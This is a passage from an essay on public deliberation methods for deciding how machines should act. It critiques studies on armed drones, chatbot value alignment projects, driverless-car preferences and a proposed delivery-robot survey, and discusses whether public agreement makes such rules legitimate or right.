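The method is also slow: the kidney project took a year and a half. A city deciding on delivery robots would probably want something quicker. Researchers have since used the method for radioactive waste and, as Involve's *Deliberative mapping* records, for climate policy in Norfolk in 2016.

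### Experts rank what an armed drone may do

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested a shorter procedure, called value deliberation, on the subject of autonomous weapons. Participants rank options, discuss the values at stake and rank the options again. The researchers invited 33 experts, and 14 took part in two online sessions. They came from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policymaking, industry and a non-governmental organisation. Two filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time, which left 12 usable sets of answers.

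In the scenario, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing roadside bombs, and detects movement behind a rock 300 metres from them. Before the session, participants wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked all six. During the session, they marked which of 16 values, such as safety, accountability and human dignity, each option promoted or threatened. They then discussed those values and ranked the options again. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, which here means adding up the places participants gave each option, so the lowest total wins.

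| Option | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise weapons and warn the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Recognise weapons and ask permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| Identify the people as opponents with 99% confidence and ask permission to fire | 3 | 3 |
| Recognise weapons and fire automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Identify the people as opponents with 99% confidence and fire automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

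The only change in the combined order was between the two options in which the drone fires on its own. The researchers conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, sometimes without their noticing, because most participants said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion this strong. When one person swaps two neighbouring options, the gap between the options' totals changes by two points, so a single participant could have reversed a one-point lead. People may also rank six options slightly differently a few days later for no particular reason. A comparison group that ranked the options twice without discussion would have shown how often this happens.

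The last-place ranking of "none of the options is acceptable" is also easy to misread. Anyone who accepts a drone that only gives warnings has a reason to reject that statement, even if they think a drone should never fire by itself. Asking participants to draw a line between the acceptable and unacceptable options would have been clearer.

The discussion was more informative than the totals. An expert in computer vision thought 99% confidence was too uncertain to rely on, while military participants without that expertise took the figure as a sign that the system was more reliable. A second ranking can't show whether anyone resolved this disagreement about what the number meant. The participants were experts, and the researchers expect other people might well rank the options differently.

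### Writing alone before the group agrees

Another way to protect individual judgements is to have people write them down before anyone speaks. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried this in three pilot studies in 2024. Their "moral exercises" are meant to train people who oversee AI systems, not to measure public opinion, but the procedure would suit that purpose too.

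The fullest version took four hours at a digital services company in Milan. Thirteen employees considered a virtual assistant the company was developing to answer staff questions about policies and projects. Each person worked alone to list risks and recommendations, then chose the most important risk and the most important recommendation. They then sat in a circle and read out what they had written, without explaining or defending it, while the others took notes. Next, each person chose a recommendation by someone else. Small groups discussed the collected recommendations only after these steps. Each group reported the two recommendations with the most agreement and added a third, which could combine similar proposals or keep an unusual one.

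This order improves on an open discussion because everyone contributes before a confident speaker can set the direction, and the worksheets preserve ideas that the group later drops. The third recommendation gives groups a reason to look again at isolated views. But the readings weren't anonymous, and participants came from different levels of the company. An employee who thinks the assistant will be used to monitor staff may not want to read that out in front of a manager.

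Participants strongly agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the assistant's quality, but they understood quality in different ways, from the accuracy of the data to how the company handles feedback. If the company set up the committee, its members could disagree about what to check.

The other two pilots, one with 20 people at a research workshop and one with 15 students, lasted 90 minutes and left out the small groups. Participants considered AI tutors for universities. They didn't make a joint decision, but one student said the group still concentrated on shared concerns such as privacy, whereas working alone they would have put sustainability first. Some people at the research workshop worried that the final summary would lose marginal views. Crafa and Scantamburlo think this worry arose partly because they had cut the small-group step. That is plausible, but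 they didn't compare the two versions with similar participants or ask people for their own priorities again afterwards.

### From individual answers to rules for chatbots

A company that wants to base a chatbot's behaviour on public opinion has to combine people's views into shared rules, because the chatbot gives one answer at a time. Several projects have tried to do this. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, for example, asked people to submit short statements and vote on other people's. It used those with broad support to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training the model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that agreement on such statements can mean very little. One of the statements was that the AI should be fun, and two people who vote for that may mean quite different things by it.

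Their alternative begins with a chatbot built on GPT-4, which interviewed 500 Americans, representative of the population in age, sex and politics, each about one of three difficult requests to an AI model. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. The chatbot asked what the model should pay attention to when it answers. If a participant replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own life or about someone they admired. It then summarised the answer as a "values card". Someone who starts with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping the girl make her own decision without pushing an agenda.

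Participants next read three short stories, each about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. By "wiser", Klingefjord and colleagues mean that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. The researchers linked two values if most participants agreed that the person had become wiser. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links, each tied to a context such as advising someone in distress.

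To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose 60 residents of the robot town say that a robot should follow the traffic rules, 30 that it should get help quickly, and ten that it should get help without humiliating the person who fell. The traffic rules would win a vote. But PageRank can put the last value first if most people who compare the values think that getting help quickly is wiser than following the rules, and that avoiding humiliation as well is wiser still. A good idea can therefore rank highly even if few people propose it. In the abortion case, some values from women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top.

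About 89% of participants thought the result was fair, even if their own value did not win. The judgements behind the graph are less reliable than this suggests, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A well-written story could persuade people of a change in either direction, and a better language model would only make the stories more persuasive. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants a story with the opposite change. If majorities support both stories, the link between the two values is not evidence that one is wiser than the other.

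The number of judgements is also small. Five hundred people reading three stories each make 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per link on average. With so few, chance can easily reverse a narrow majority. An error in one link can also affect the ranking of other values further along the chain.

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) divide the work between the public and experts. They argue that people often disagree about a rule because they predict different effects, even when they want the same outcome. The public therefore chose objectives for how a chatbot should respond to questions about mental health, and seven mental health experts wrote rules to achieve them.

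About 300 members of the US public first contributed statements online, and GPT-4 turned those with the broadest support into draft objectives. The experts revised the drafts in a two-hour workshop, and about 300 members of the public then voted on the results. A statement's score for breadth of support is the percentage who support it in the group where support is lowest. If 90% of younger people and 60% of older people support a statement, it scores 60. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 70 and ranks higher, even though fewer people may support it overall.

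The final sets of objectives received 96% to 98% support, compared with 76% for a mental health policy that some of the same researchers developed earlier with a similar process. Konya and colleagues suspect the difference comes from separating objectives from predictions. That may be right, but objectives are also easier to support because they leave out trade-offs.

The same trade-offs arise when the researchers use the experts' rules to score the chatbot's answers. For each objective, they subtract the share of experts who think a rule would hurt it from the share who think it would help. The rule's weight is the average of these differences across all the objectives. Suppose there are only two objectives, users' survival in a crisis and confidentiality. If all the experts agree that alerting the emergency services would help survival and harm confidentiality, the rule gets +1 and −1,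 so its weight is zero and it has no effect on the score. The average treats the two objectives as equally important, although nearly everyone might support both and still think survival matters more.

| Project | What individuals contribute | What the project combines | Who decides what the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Short statements and votes | Statements with support across groups of voters | The public proposes principles, and a model interprets them |
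| Moral graph | A value from an interview and judgements about which values are wiser | Links between values in a particular context | The public ranks values, and a model applies them |
| Chain of Alignment | Statements and votes on objectives | Objectives with support in every part of the population | Experts write rules for the public's objectives |

Unlike these projects, Google DeepMind's STELA had members of the public talk to one another. Its researchers held discussions about chatbot answers with four underrepresented communities in the United States. This kind of discussion can bring out concerns that a national majority would outvote, but it can't show how the whole country would rank those concerns.

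### Choices that affect the result

Interviewing people before they meet gives researchers a record of what each person thought, including objections that never come up in the group. It may also change the discussion, because someone who has spent 40 minutes defending a position may hold it more firmly or may have found its weak points. Interviews after the meeting can reveal why people changed their minds or kept quiet, but people may misremember what they thought before. The specialists in the kidney project had interviews both before and after meeting, which is the best arrangement if there is time.

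A study can show who changed their views only if the same people take part in both stages. Using different people avoids rehearsal effects and brings in more views, but any difference between the stages may then come from the people instead of the method. Tindana, Depuur and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem in *Informed consent in genomic research and biobanking*, which isn't about machines. They held 21 individual interviews and 14 focus groups in northern Ghana, mostly with people who had taken part in a genetic study or refused to, then built on the themes in two deliberative workshops of eight people each. Most of the people they spoke to accepted giving consent once for future uses of their blood samples. Members of research ethics committees were among those who particularly wanted researchers to keep participants informed afterwards. But only committee members attended the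 workshops, so it's impossible to tell whether deliberation or their job made them more demanding.

Researchers also have to decide whether the group sees the earlier answers. If it doesn't, a rare objection from the interviews may go undefended in a small group. Researchers can easily solve this by putting the main reasons from the interviews on cards. The cards should not show how many people gave each reason, because the group would then know which side has more support before it has considered the arguments.

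The choice of options can matter as much as the discussion. The Delft researchers fixed theirs in advance and acknowledge that participants could not propose others. An expert who wanted the drone to fire a warning shot could not rank that option. In Milan, people wrote their own recommendations, which were harder to count because people could express the same idea in different words. A short fixed list, with space for each group to add an option, keeps the results comparable without excluding new ideas. If the list comes from interviews, it will also depend less on what the researchers thought of themselves.

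Finally, researchers have to decide whether and when to re-test people in private. Some people in the earlier experiments went back to their first answers once they were alone, so any claim that discussion changed people's minds is much weaker without a private re-test. Waiting a week or two is better than re-testing immediately, and people who did not join a discussion should answer again at the same time.

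### When the methods agree and when they don't

Triangulation means studying one question with several methods to see whether the results agree. The term comes from surveying, where sightings from two places fix a position that one sighting could not. A second method adds very little if it shares the first one's flaw.

Suppose interviews and group discussions each mislead researchers 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will mislead them only 4% of the time. If the errors all come from the same badly worded scenario, both could mislead them 20% of the time, and agreement would provide no reassurance. Saarinen gave participants the same scenarios alone and together, so neither stage could correct a bias in his wording. Changing the wording, the interviewer or the sample between stages makes agreement more convincing but disagreement harder to explain.

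Results can also complement each other. Most of the Americans whom Keswani and his colleagues interviewed about kidneys wanted a lot of human oversight of AI, while nearly all the English jurors preferred the most accurate kidney-matching system, even though it gave no explanations. The two groups were answering different questions, and a hospital could respect both preferences by having doctors check the system's matches. Together, the findings raise the problem of how a doctor can check a decision without knowing the reasons for it, which neither study examined.

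People contradict themselves when they give incompatible answers to the same question, but many apparent contradictions between interviews and group deliberation are answers to different questions. Emil may say in an interview that he would rather the robot never filmed anyone, then agree in a group to filming with the faces blurred. The interviewer asked what he wanted and the group asked what everyone could accept, and he answered both honestly. The student who would have put sustainability first may also have accepted privacy as the group's priority without changing her own. Neither answer is a mistake, and a researcher who reports only one leaves something out.

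Sometimes one result deserves less trust than the other. If Emil objected to filming because he thought the robot sent its films to the police, and the group learned that it doesn't, his interview answer rested on a false belief. If he agreed in the group but objected again in private, saying he hadn't wanted to hold everyone up, the group's decision is weak evidence of what he thinks is right. The researchers need to know why the answers differ before they can choose between them, and averaging the two would hide the reason.

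### A study of delivery robots

A city could spend less than a year and a half studying what a delivery robot should do when it passes someone who has fallen. The table shows one possible design, with numbers that are a compromise between cost and precision.

| Step | People | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interviews of 45 minutes | 30 residents drawn by lot and 10 chosen for their experience | Which options and reasons exist |
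| 2. Survey | 1,000 residents drawn by lot | How common each view is before discussion |
| 3. Discussions of 90 minutes | 72 survey respondents in 12 groups of six | Which rules groups can agree on, and which objections remain |
| 4. Private re-test two weeks later | The same 72, and 72 who did not meet | Whether discussion has a lasting effect on private judgements |
| 5. Follow-up interviews of 30 minutes | One person from each group | Why people may have changed their minds or gone along with the group |

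If everyone drawn takes part, 30 random interviews have a 96% chance of including someone with a view that 10% of residents hold, and a 79% chance for a view that 5% hold. The other ten interviews should go to people the lottery could easily miss, such as wheelchair users, people who have fallen in the street and couriers who may lose work to the robots. Interviewers should leave the options open and ask whether the city should have the robots at all.

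The survey then uses the options from the interviews, including rejecting all robots. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, though people who don't respond may differ from those who do. The survey also collects the first private answers for the later steps, so group members don't need long interviews beforehand.

The researchers draw 144 people from the respondents who are willing to attend a meeting and assign half of them at random to the groups. Both halves receive the same briefing and the same cards with reasons from the interviews, so the researchers can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading the arguments. Comparing the volunteers' first answers with those of other respondents would show whether the volunteers already differed from them.

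Each group tries to agree on a rule but can report that it failed. Members can attach objections to any decision, and they vote by secret ballot before they leave. The researchers should count the verdicts as 12 results, not 72, and compare each with the group members' earlier survey answers. They should send out the last questionnaire only after the meetings, so that nobody can fill it in early, as happened in Delft.

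The re-test can detect only a fairly large effect. If members of the same group resemble one another slightly (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), support for a rule would have to differ by about 17 percentage points between the people who met and the comparison group to be distinguishable from chance. Doubling the number of groups would reduce this to about 12 points. The interviews and discussions in the table total 54 hours of conversation, which a small team could record and transcribe.

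Suppose 60% of the survey respondents want the robot to film, but ten of the 12 groups decide against it. If the volunteers had answered like everyone else, only about two groups would have started with a majority against filming, so the discussions clearly affected the verdicts. If two weeks later 38% of those who met support filming, compared with 59% of those who didn't, the discussions probably changed people's private judgements too. If the figures are 57% and 59%, most of the change did not last, and the follow-up interviewers should ask whether people had accepted a compromise or just hadn't wanted to argue.

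## Whether public agreement can settle how machines should act

If the city runs its study and 10 of the 12 groups reject filming, the council will know a good deal about what residents think, but not yet whether it is wrong for a robot to film an injured person. To infer that from residents' views, the council needs an argument with at least one premise from outside the study.

### Acceptance, legitimacy and rightness

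Someone who defends a rule for a machine by citing public support could be making any of three claims. The first is that people accept the rule, meaning they are content for the machine to follow it. The second is that the rule is legitimate, meaning the way people chose it gives everyone a reason to comply, including those who wanted something else. The third is that the rule is morally right.

A rule can be publicly accepted, legitimate or morally right without being the other two. Suppose a company has its delivery robots stop, film the scene and call for help, but asks nobody first and secretly sells the films. Residents who know only that the robots fetch ambulances may gladly accept the rule, though nobody with any authority chose it and it wrongs the people on film. Now suppose the council adopts the rule after open hearings and a proper vote, and residents turn against it when they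 see the first films. The rule stays legitimate until the council repeals it, though it may be wrong. Finally, it could be right for the robot to call for help and wait with its camera off, even in a town where nobody has proposed such a rule and most people would complain about late deliveries.

The last case assumes that a rule can be right whatever the town thinks. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that this is a modest assumption. Anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust already thinks it is true that it is unjust, and few people would say this depends on whether most people like it.

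"Most residents accept the rule" doesn't imply "the rule is right" without a further premise. The premise that whatever most people accept is right would justify the inference, but it would also imply that slavery was right wherever most people approved of it. Habermas's discourse principle is more plausible, but it concerns what everyone affected could accept in a fair discussion, so the council would have to show that its 12 groups came close to having such a discussion. The council could instead treat agreement as evidence that the rule is right, but it would then have to defend the premise that people who judge under certain conditions are usually right.

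Verdiesen, Dignum and Van Den Hoven (2018) argue in *Measuring moral acceptability in E-deliberation* that participation by definition leads to results that society accepts, but offers no guidance on whether those results are morally acceptable. The first claim is too strong, since people who take part and lose often don't accept the result, but the second seems right. To address this, they propose an online platform that guides participants through a structured moral debate and meets Fishkin's five conditions for good deliberation. That should improve people's judgements, but well-informed and sincere people can still be wrong.

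### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a procedure for turning public attitudes into policy. They reject simply programming machines to follow the public's strongest preferences, because some of those preferences should never count. The Moral Machine did not ask visitors whether they would spare their own ethnic group first, but smaller studies suggest that some people would discriminate by race. They also reject simply ignoring the public, as John Harris would prefer, because a government would then need a moral theory to use instead, and philosophers don't agree on one. Philosophers' theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases, and philosophers are a small and possibly unusual group whose intuitions also shift with the wording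 of a case.

The procedure adapts reflective equilibrium, a method Rawls outlined in 1951. A person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit. Someone who thinks that robots must never film people without consent, but is glad that a robot filmed a hit-and-run driver, has to give up one of these views or explain why this case is different. CREP starts with the judgements of a whole population instead of one person's.

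Policymakers first screen the public's answers, setting aside those that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood. They check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and resemble the wider population. Where possible, they also use people's behaviour to correct what they say. Savulescu and colleagues give the example of prenatal testing. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do.

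Correcting people's stated approval to match what they would do themselves makes sense for predicting behaviour, but it is risky for learning their moral preferences. In Bonnefon's surveys, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but were reluctant to buy one. A policymaker who corrected the approval to match the reluctance would replace people's moral judgement with their self-interest.

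Next, a panel tests the remaining attitudes against ethical principles. It can include policymakers, lawyers, scientists, ethicists and members of the public, and it can draw on earlier citizens' juries to find out what the survey answers meant. The panel could use the principles most popular with the public, which would help legitimacy, or the theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, which would help justification. Savulescu and colleagues lean towards the philosophers' theories but want some balance.

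The panel then tests a given attitude for coherence by asking how many of the rival theories support it. If several do, the government can justify the policy to more people and relies less on any one theory being true. Rawls's method allows principles to change, but CREP leaves the theories as they are, because a government can't wait for philosophers to settle their differences.

The panel drops a public attitude, however popular, if all or most reasonable moral theories reject it. Where reasonable theories disagree, public attitudes should have much more influence. But Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread attitude that some theories support and others reject. This is likely to be the usual situation with machines. The procedure ends in a proposal, and a democratic government still has to decide whether to adopt it.

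### What the procedure makes of the driverless-car preferences

Savulescu and colleagues try the procedure on three of the Moral Machine's preferences, and on a preference for saving people without disabilities, which one of the researchers found in separate work. They compare these preferences with three moral theories. The Kantian view, as they describe it, forbids trading one person's rights for the good of others, and they see this view in the German commission's ban on using personal features. Utilitarians want the most well-being overall. Contractualists, in Rawls's version, ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash.

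| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women before men | Against | Against | Against | Dropped |
| Save the young | Against | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | More deliberation needed |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for the most severe disabilities only | More evidence needed |

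Contractualists can argue for saving the larger group by comparing chances of survival. Suppose a car can save one person or five, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of survival is five in six if the car always saves the larger group, and one in two if it tosses a coin. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five people over one, and the other two chose to toss a coin.

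The procedure works best on sex, where it gives a principled reason to ignore a preference found all over the world. The result on numbers is less secure than it looks in the table. Savulescu and colleagues mention a psychological study in which people who didn't know who they would be made much the same choices as utilitarians. If contractualism and utilitarianism nearly always agree, their agreement adds little to the support of either one alone. If the panel instead replaced contractualism with a theory that forbids sacrificing anyone for others, two of its theories would conflict with the public's preference. The Kantian view might conflict with it less than it appears to, though, because the German commission allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

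The treatment of age is also somewhat circular, because ordinary people's intuitions help define the test that those intuitions have to pass. Savulescu and colleagues work out what contractualism implies by using the responses of survey participants who preferred a coin toss when two life expectancies were close, such as 40 and 41 years.

The screening was lenient too. Savulescu and colleagues worry that the site's visitors were mostly young men, but are reassured that no demographic factor reversed any of the nine preferences, and that people who saw text answered like people who saw pictures. However, visitors of every age and sex were volunteers, who may differ from the wider public. Neither check addresses the lack of an option to treat the young and the old equally, which most people chose when Bigman and Gray offered it. On that evidence, the preference for the young should have been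 marked as uncertain before the second step.

### Why a mistaken rule can still bind people

Estlund defends the authority of democratic decisions without claiming that they are usually the best ones. He compares them to verdicts in criminal trials. Within limits, even a mistaken verdict binds people because of how the jury reached it. If a jury convicts an innocent man after a fair trial, the jailer has a duty not to free him, and if it acquits a guilty one, his neighbours have a duty not to punish him themselves.

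Fairness alone doesn't give a decision authority. A coin toss is fair, but it couldn't justify sending someone to prison. Trials have authority partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make them tend towards the truth. Estlund thinks democratic decisions need a similar tendency, but only a modest one. They must do better than chance, and better than any other method that all reasonable points of view could accept. He argues that being right isn't enough to give someone authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Not all reasonable points of view could accept rule by experts, even if the experts know best, because people reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

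On this view, a car owner who thinks the law's crash rule is a mistake should not reprogram the car, for roughly the same reason that a vigilante should not overrule a jury. But she doesn't have to believe the rule is right. Estlund says the procedure doesn't give people much reason to change their opinions about justice. *Is moral deference reasonably acceptable?* (2017) discusses the obvious difficulty that, if voting is a better guide than one person's judgement, the outvoted person seems to have some reason to change her mind. Estlund can reply that a vote can have authority without being the most accurate method available, so the outvoted person can accept that it binds her and still trust her own judgement more.

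Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, goes further and argues that legitimacy depends only on whether the process was politically and epistemically fair, with no separate standard for a good outcome. This view doesn't require showing that votes tend to reach the right answer, but it gives even less reason to think a legitimate crash rule is right.

Neither argument gives much authority to the groups studied so far. Their members are volunteers rather than elected representatives, and a town does not have to obey 12 such groups. Their verdicts remain advice unless a body with the power to make them binding adopts them.

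### Whether surviving an argument is evidence

The simplest argument for trusting a group is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. In a group of 15, the majority is right 79% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only 21% of the time if each has a 40% chance, perhaps because they share a prejudice. Nobody knows which case describes the public's judgements about robots, and people who have just deliberated together do not judge independently.

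Discussion might also help when each person has only part of the answer, because the group can combine what its members know and discard bad arguments one by one. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) illustrates this with the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*. One juror produces a knife, bought around the corner from the court, that is just like the supposedly unusual murder weapon. Another grew up in a slum and knows how people hold such knives, which casts doubt on the eyewitness.

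Moral discussions about machines include many factual claims. In the town's discussion, for example, the retired nurse knew that people who have had a stroke often can't call for help. No one can use physical evidence to refute the claim that filming a helpless person is degrading, but the group can test it for consistency. A resident who objects to the robot's camera but not to the camera above the bank would have to explain the difference.

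Estlund and Landemore also discuss Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a random, varied group solves problems better than a group of the best individual solvers, because its members get stuck in different places. The members need to differ in how they think about a problem. Differences in their fundamental values would hinder the group, and some disagreements about machines are about fundamental values.

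A more awkward objection is that nobody can measure how often a method finds the right answer without knowing the answers. Laboratory experiments can show that groups do better on riddles and sums, which have known solutions, but crash rules have none. Researchers can check whether participants became better informed, but being better informed makes better judgement more likely without guaranteeing it.

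People may agree for reasons that have nothing to do with whether they are right. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller imagines that scientists agree, based on several kinds of study, that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The agreement would then be poor evidence. He would trust a consensus more if its members had different backgrounds and interests, meant the same thing by their words, and relied on several kinds of evidence. But even a varied group's agreement can be unreliable. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about doctrine but all condemn homosexuality, and Miller doesn't count their agreement as evidence that it is wrong.

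The English jurors who nearly all chose the most accurate kidney-matching system meet some of these conditions. They were a mixed group and voted by secret ballot. But they had all seen the same presentations, and any of them might one day need a kidney. A shared interest like this would count against a consensus in science, but it is less clear that it does in ethics, because people's interests are part of what makes a rule right or wrong. If everyone a system affects has a strong interest in its accuracy, that interest is a reason to make the system accurate, as well as an explanation of why they voted for it. This argument only works if the people who agree include everyone whose interests are at stake.

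### What a lasting disagreement can tell

Requiring a group to agree may destroy useful information. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that demanding near-unanimity from scientists makes their discussions worse and their reports of those discussions less honest. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and a minority that the others can't dismiss improves that quality. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members let a conclusion stand as the group's even though some still disagree, and the group reports the disagreement accurately.

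The same practice would have helped Saarinen, whose ban on harming bystanders passed by a 3–2 vote. A regulator would learn more from the ban if also told that two people had heard the case for protecting bystanders and still rejected it.

Landemore and Page (2014), in *Deliberation and disagreement*, think the value of consensus depends on the task. When people are looking for a solution, unanimity is a good sign, because it suggests nobody can think of a better one. When they are making a prediction, they do better to keep their differences, which Landemore and Page call "positive dissensus", and combine their estimates. Suppose three residents expect the robots to raise 10, 30 and 50 false alarms a month, and the true number is 32. Their average is 30, which is off by two. If the most confident resident had persuaded the others to agree on 50, the group would have been off by 18, and the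 council would not have known that anyone expected fewer.

Choosing a rule for robots involves two tasks, predicting what each rule would do and deciding which one to adopt. A group could collect predictions privately and argue only about the decision. A dispute about whether rescue matters more than privacy doesn't fit either task well, because the people in it want different things.

Some disputes of that sort may never end. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, describe disagreements that continue even when everyone means well and nobody is in a hurry, and that often outlast the laws meant to settle them. Abortion is one of their examples, and weapons that choose their own targets could well become another. They also think such conflicts can lead to moral progress, as the campaigns for women's votes and civil rights did.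 If a group of citizens in 1900 had needed unanimity to support votes for women, the law would probably not have changed. Most dissenters are not ahead of their time, but a persistent objection is a reason to examine it again and to make the rule easy to change.

### Reasons from interviews and verdicts from groups

An argument against the filming rule might go like this:

1. Filming people who can't consent wrongs them, unless it is necessary to help them.
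2. The robot can get help just as quickly without filming.
3. Therefore the robot should not film.

An interviewer could learn the first premise from one resident, and hearing it from 50 more would not make it truer, so a small sample is less of a problem here than it is for estimating opinion. Interviews can also supply considerations that a survey's designers left out. Savulescu and colleagues note that the Moral Machine article did not report how responsibility for creating a risk should count. The Basel experts and the Finnish participants raised the issue themselves when they argued that passengers had accepted the risk of the journey.

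A group can test the premise by raising objections. Someone may point out that ambulance crews treat unconscious people without consent, and the group may answer with the exception "unless it is necessary to help them." If 12 separate groups challenge the premise and all still accept it, the council has some reason to rely on it, though their agreement could have other explanations. The second premise is a question for the ambulance service.

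The groups' verdicts are less useful without their reasons. If five groups reject filming to protect people's dignity and five reject it because cameras would make deliveries more expensive, all ten oppose filming, but only five verdicts support the first premise. If the ambulance service finds that films save lives, the second premise fails, and the verdicts of groups that relied on it no longer support a ban.

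### When the people most affected are absent

In 2016, Colombians narrowly rejected a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas in a referendum. According to Verdiesen and colleagues, rural people who had suffered most from the war voted in favour, but city dwellers, who were much less affected, outvoted them. Public deliberation can also leave out affected groups entirely. The English juries considered recruitment software without hearing from rejected applicants, and a panel on farm robots cannot include the chickens affected by them.

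If nobody who has fallen in the street took part, this affects the three claims differently. The council can still say that the participants accepted the filming rule, but not that the people who will be filmed accept it. The rule is also less legitimate, at least if the council could have invited people who have fallen and didn't. A public vote alone would not fix this, because people who rarely fall would easily outnumber them. The rule might still be right, but the council has less reason to think so, because there may have been nobody in the room who could raise the strongest objection.

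Participants in the research that Savulescu and colleagues describe always put people without disabilities first, even when the disability was mild. One argument for this preference is that disability makes life much worse. But most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and many disabled people report that they are highly satisfied with their lives. A panel without disabled members could therefore agree unanimously, and in good faith, on a rule based on a factual mistake.

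It doesn't follow that the people most affected should decide alone. Car passengers have a great deal to lose from a rule that sacrifices passengers, as pedestrians do from the opposite rule, and each side's stake could distort its judgement. The affected people are owed a real chance to object and an answer to their objections. The interviews set aside for people whom a lottery could miss would help, provided every group has to answer the reasons they produce. The council could also ask relatives and carers to speak for people with advanced dementia, although a carer may value a quick rescue more than the person on the ground would.

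Before the robots arrive, nobody knows exactly whom they will film. After six months, the council could find the people who were filmed and ask what they think of the rules. A rule that every group accepted might look different to someone who was filmed lying on the pavement, and the council should be ready to change it.
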